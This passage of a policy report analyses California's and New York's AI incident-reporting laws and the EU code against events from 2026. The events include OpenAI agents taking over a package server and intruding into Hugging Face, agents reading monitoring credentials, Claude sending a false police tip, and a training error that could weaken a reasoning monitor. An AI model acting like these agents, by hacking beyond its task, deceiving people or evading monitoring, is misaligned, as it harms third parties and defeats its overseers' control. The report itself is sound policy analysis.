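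California and New York will each publish an annual summary of the reports with the companies' names removed. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, and New York's a year later. Readers will not be able to check a company's post-mortem against what it told the state. Nuclear peer review has the same drawback, though under these state laws a government agency holds the original reports.

In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under these provisions. A $1 million fine is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that California can fine. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover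 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Two other provisions may matter more than the reporting rule. Both states can penalize a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework, even if nobody was hurt. They also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that published a dishonest post-mortem about such a risk could therefore be liable for the post-mortem itself.

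New York's law also expressly allows a large developer to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm. A developer could therefore respond to an enforcement action by blaming a testing contractor, as Meta did in its public response to a safety failure. Companies could generally make that argument without the provision, and sometimes it will be correct.

### Protection for whistleblowers

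SB 53 protects employees who disclose information they reasonably believe reveals a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

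Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the complaints and responses with officers and directors every quarter. Anthropic's quarterly reports to its board are therefore partly required by law.

The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security responder at OpenAI would probably qualify, but an engineer who builds training environments might not. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The list of recipients also omits journalists and outside evaluators, so this section does not protect an employee for talking to METR, as Tomek Korbak did before OpenAI dismissed him.

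The final New York text has no whistleblower section. In Europe, the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

### Four events tested against the definitions

Applying the definitions to real events makes them easier to judge. New York's law was not yet in force for any of these four events, but its definitions match California's, so the answers would be the same.

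| Event | California and New York | EU code | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 alert at OpenAI | Probably not reportable | Unclear | Whether the agents "deceived" OpenAI, and how much risk they demonstrated |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Not reportable, according to California | Probably reportable, if the code covers the models | No death or injury; the EU code includes cyberattacks |
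| False tip to Philadelphia police | Not reportable | Almost certainly not | No serious harm, and the model did not deceive its developer |
| Accidental training on reasoning | Not reportable | Not reportable | The error was the company's, with no known harm |

The June 27 alert is the hardest case. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents took over the package server, so only the definition about deception could apply. SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques". Creating unauthorized accounts got around OpenAI's controls, but a company could say that the agents had exploited a weak system without trying to mislead anyone.

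Another difficulty is that the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", and the agents were taking a hacking test. The natural reading is that the exclusion would not apply, because a test of hacking against assigned targets was not designed to make agents deceive OpenAI. OpenAI could answer that it had removed the safeguards to see how far the agents would go. Even if OpenAI lost that argument, the state would still have to prove that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

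If the event did qualify, New York's rule could have required a report by June 30, 11 days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, in the middle of the attack, but only if the on-call staff had recognized the event as a critical safety incident.

SB 53 covers a cyberattack conducted without meaningful human oversight, as the Hugging Face intrusion was, only if it is the materialization of a catastrophic risk. The theft of code and data fell far short of the required 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The rule on loss of control requires death or bodily injury, and the rule on deception covers only deception of the developer, not of Hugging Face. The state said the intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

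The agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19 comes closer to meeting the definition because they read credentials for the company's monitoring tool, though reading credentials is different from using them to deceive the people monitoring the agents.

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Pho reports that Wiener considers it a mistake that SB 53 doesn't cover the hack. SB 1047 would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including through autonomous behaviour no user had requested. It might have covered the hack, though lawyers could have argued about how much the risk had risen. OpenAI also wants a stronger law, and in August it proposed that California amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety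 laws*).

Whether European rules required OpenAI to report the intrusion depends on which models they cover. The AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the intrusion. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, was also involved. If the code applied, OpenAI's first report was due around July 25, five days after it linked the break-in to its agents. The code does not require companies to publish these reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent one.

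It is much clearer that **the false police tip** did not have to be reported. Claude tried to deceive the police rather than Anthropic, and a spam filter stopped the tip. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also may not have used enough computing power in training to fall under SB 53. California still would not have required a report if a detective had believed the tip and arrested an innocent person, because a wrongful arrest is neither death nor bodily injury.

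**Accidental training on reasoning** falls outside the definitions because it was a developer's mistake, and the definitions cover only harm and model behavior. The mistake might have taught a model to hide its intentions, but the duty to report would arise only once a model had deceived its developer in a dangerous way. By then, monitoring might no longer detect the deception.

Other parts of the law could still cover the error. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and an honest assessment would mention that a monitor had been weakened. If a company knew about the error but kept assuring the public that its graders never saw the reasoning, it could breach the ban on misleading statements.

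### The industry's case for voluntary sharing

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thinks the law should leave most near misses to voluntary channels. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) separates formal reports triggered by a defined event from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge, and places near misses and precursors in the second category.

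The Frontier Model Forum's main argument is that companies will share fewer near misses with competitors if doing so could trigger a duty to report them to a regulator. It also warns that broad definitions would bury serious cases under trivial ones, and that short deadlines produce unreliable reports when they require companies to explain causes they may not yet understand. For example, Anthropic published its July explanation of its intrusions within six days and later withdrew part of it.

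The objection to short deadlines is the easiest to answer, because the rules let a company report what happened before it knows why. California and New York require only a short description at first and allow amendments later, and the European code doesn't require a root-cause analysis until the final report.

The argument about incentives is stronger, but it holds only if voluntary sharing works. The Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed their sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum reports that information shared in the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gives no examples that an outsider could check. A developer's own procedural mistakes, such as letting a grader read a model's reasoning, do not clearly fit any category the agreement covers.

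The summer of 2026 was a reasonable test of the agreement. OpenAI knew by July 5 that agents had compromised its package server, and four of the Forum's members used the testing contractor whose network fault let models onto the internet. A private warning could have prompted the others to check their own tests, but Anthropic checked its own only after OpenAI's public post. Other members may have warned each other privately, but no such warning is on the public record.

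### Evidence from nine other industries

The best evidence for the opposing view comes from *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviews reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

Their case for collecting near misses is partly that these far outnumber harmful events. In one hospital study they cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times as common as harmful events. An agency that receives reports only of harm would get very little information, and get it late. Whether AI has similar ratios is unknown, but California's reporting threshold is so high that an agency could wait years for its first qualifying case.

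Wei and Heim found that near-miss systems are usually voluntary, though they could be mandatory, and that researchers agree people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. They differ from the Forum more on who should receive the reports. The Forum's system began as an exchange among companies, and the Forum is still exploring how to share with governments. Wei and Heim recommend considering channels that are also open to employees, users and outsiders, because different people see different parts of an incident. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police, for example, each knew things that the developer responsible did not.

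Aviation has the most admired voluntary reporting system. Pilots and other staff report to NASA, which removes identifying details. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975, and they have revealed hazards that no other source had. When the railroad regulator copied the arrangement, only 23 of 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

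AI looks more like rail in this respect. Wei and Heim note that AI developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details. They also note that AI staff have almost no unions to help run a joint program, as airline unions do. A voluntary system might attract the developers that already publish the most and miss the others.

Companies have also evaded compulsory reporting. Many US states require companies to report data breaches, but some states exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Where states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. SB 53's exclusion for tests could similarly tempt AI developers to avoid reporting, because nearly all the serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

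### Punishment and candour

A reporting system can help people learn from failures or hold someone responsible for them, and Wei and Heim found that few systems do both well. Punishment discourages frank reports, as advocates of blameless post-mortems argue, but if reports never have consequences, a careless company can report the same failure every year without fixing it.

SB 53 leans towards accountability. It does not prevent the attorney general from using a company's incident report in a case against that company. Its whistleblower rules protect an employee who reveals that the company has created a danger or done something wrong, but not one who admits to causing the problem. The responder who let OpenAI's June run continue, or the engineer who misconfigured a grader, would have to rely on their employer's goodwill for protection. Aviation law gives some protection to people who admit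 mistakes, which is probably one reason they report them.

The small fines also do little to encourage candour. A company that thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught faces an expected penalty in California of at most $100,000 for one unreported incident. Reporting the incident could lead to lawsuits that cost far more. Higher fines would make silence riskier but would not reduce the legal risk of reporting honestly.

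The usual solution is to have separate reporting systems for serious and less serious cases. A state could require a short report of every unauthorized intrusion into someone else's computers, whether or not anyone was hurt, and enforce the rule with substantial penalties. An agency without enforcement powers could collect reports of less serious cases in confidence, as NASA does for aviation. This would preserve most of what the Forum wants to protect, but companies could no longer choose whether to report events like the Hugging Face intrusion.

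### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing its latest models without risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The complaint relies on the law's rules about frameworks and publication, which outsiders can check, rather than its rule about incidents.

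State attorneys general have done more under other laws. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, an announcement from Pennsylvania's attorney general, describes 15 states seeking answers about the Hugging Face intrusion. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and sued the company on November 16 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

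The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and that the company recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. These are one side's allegations, but they suggest that a state learns little when its reporting law does not cover the events it wants to investigate.

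Like the suits over sycophancy, the case also illustrates the cost of candour, since Bonta is using OpenAI's own admission against it.

Private groups cannot seek penalties under SB 53, so four nonprofits also relied on the unfair competition law in November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, and lists the false Philadelphia tip among the incidents. The tip was too minor for the reporting law to cover, but it became evidence in the lawsuit partly because Anthropic disclosed it.

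California has not yet published its first annual summary of critical safety incidents, which will cover only those that the California Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. The office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's schedule of official reports, gives the due date as January 1, 2027. Under the state's reading of the threshold for such incidents, the summary could accurately list none for 2026, even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that year.
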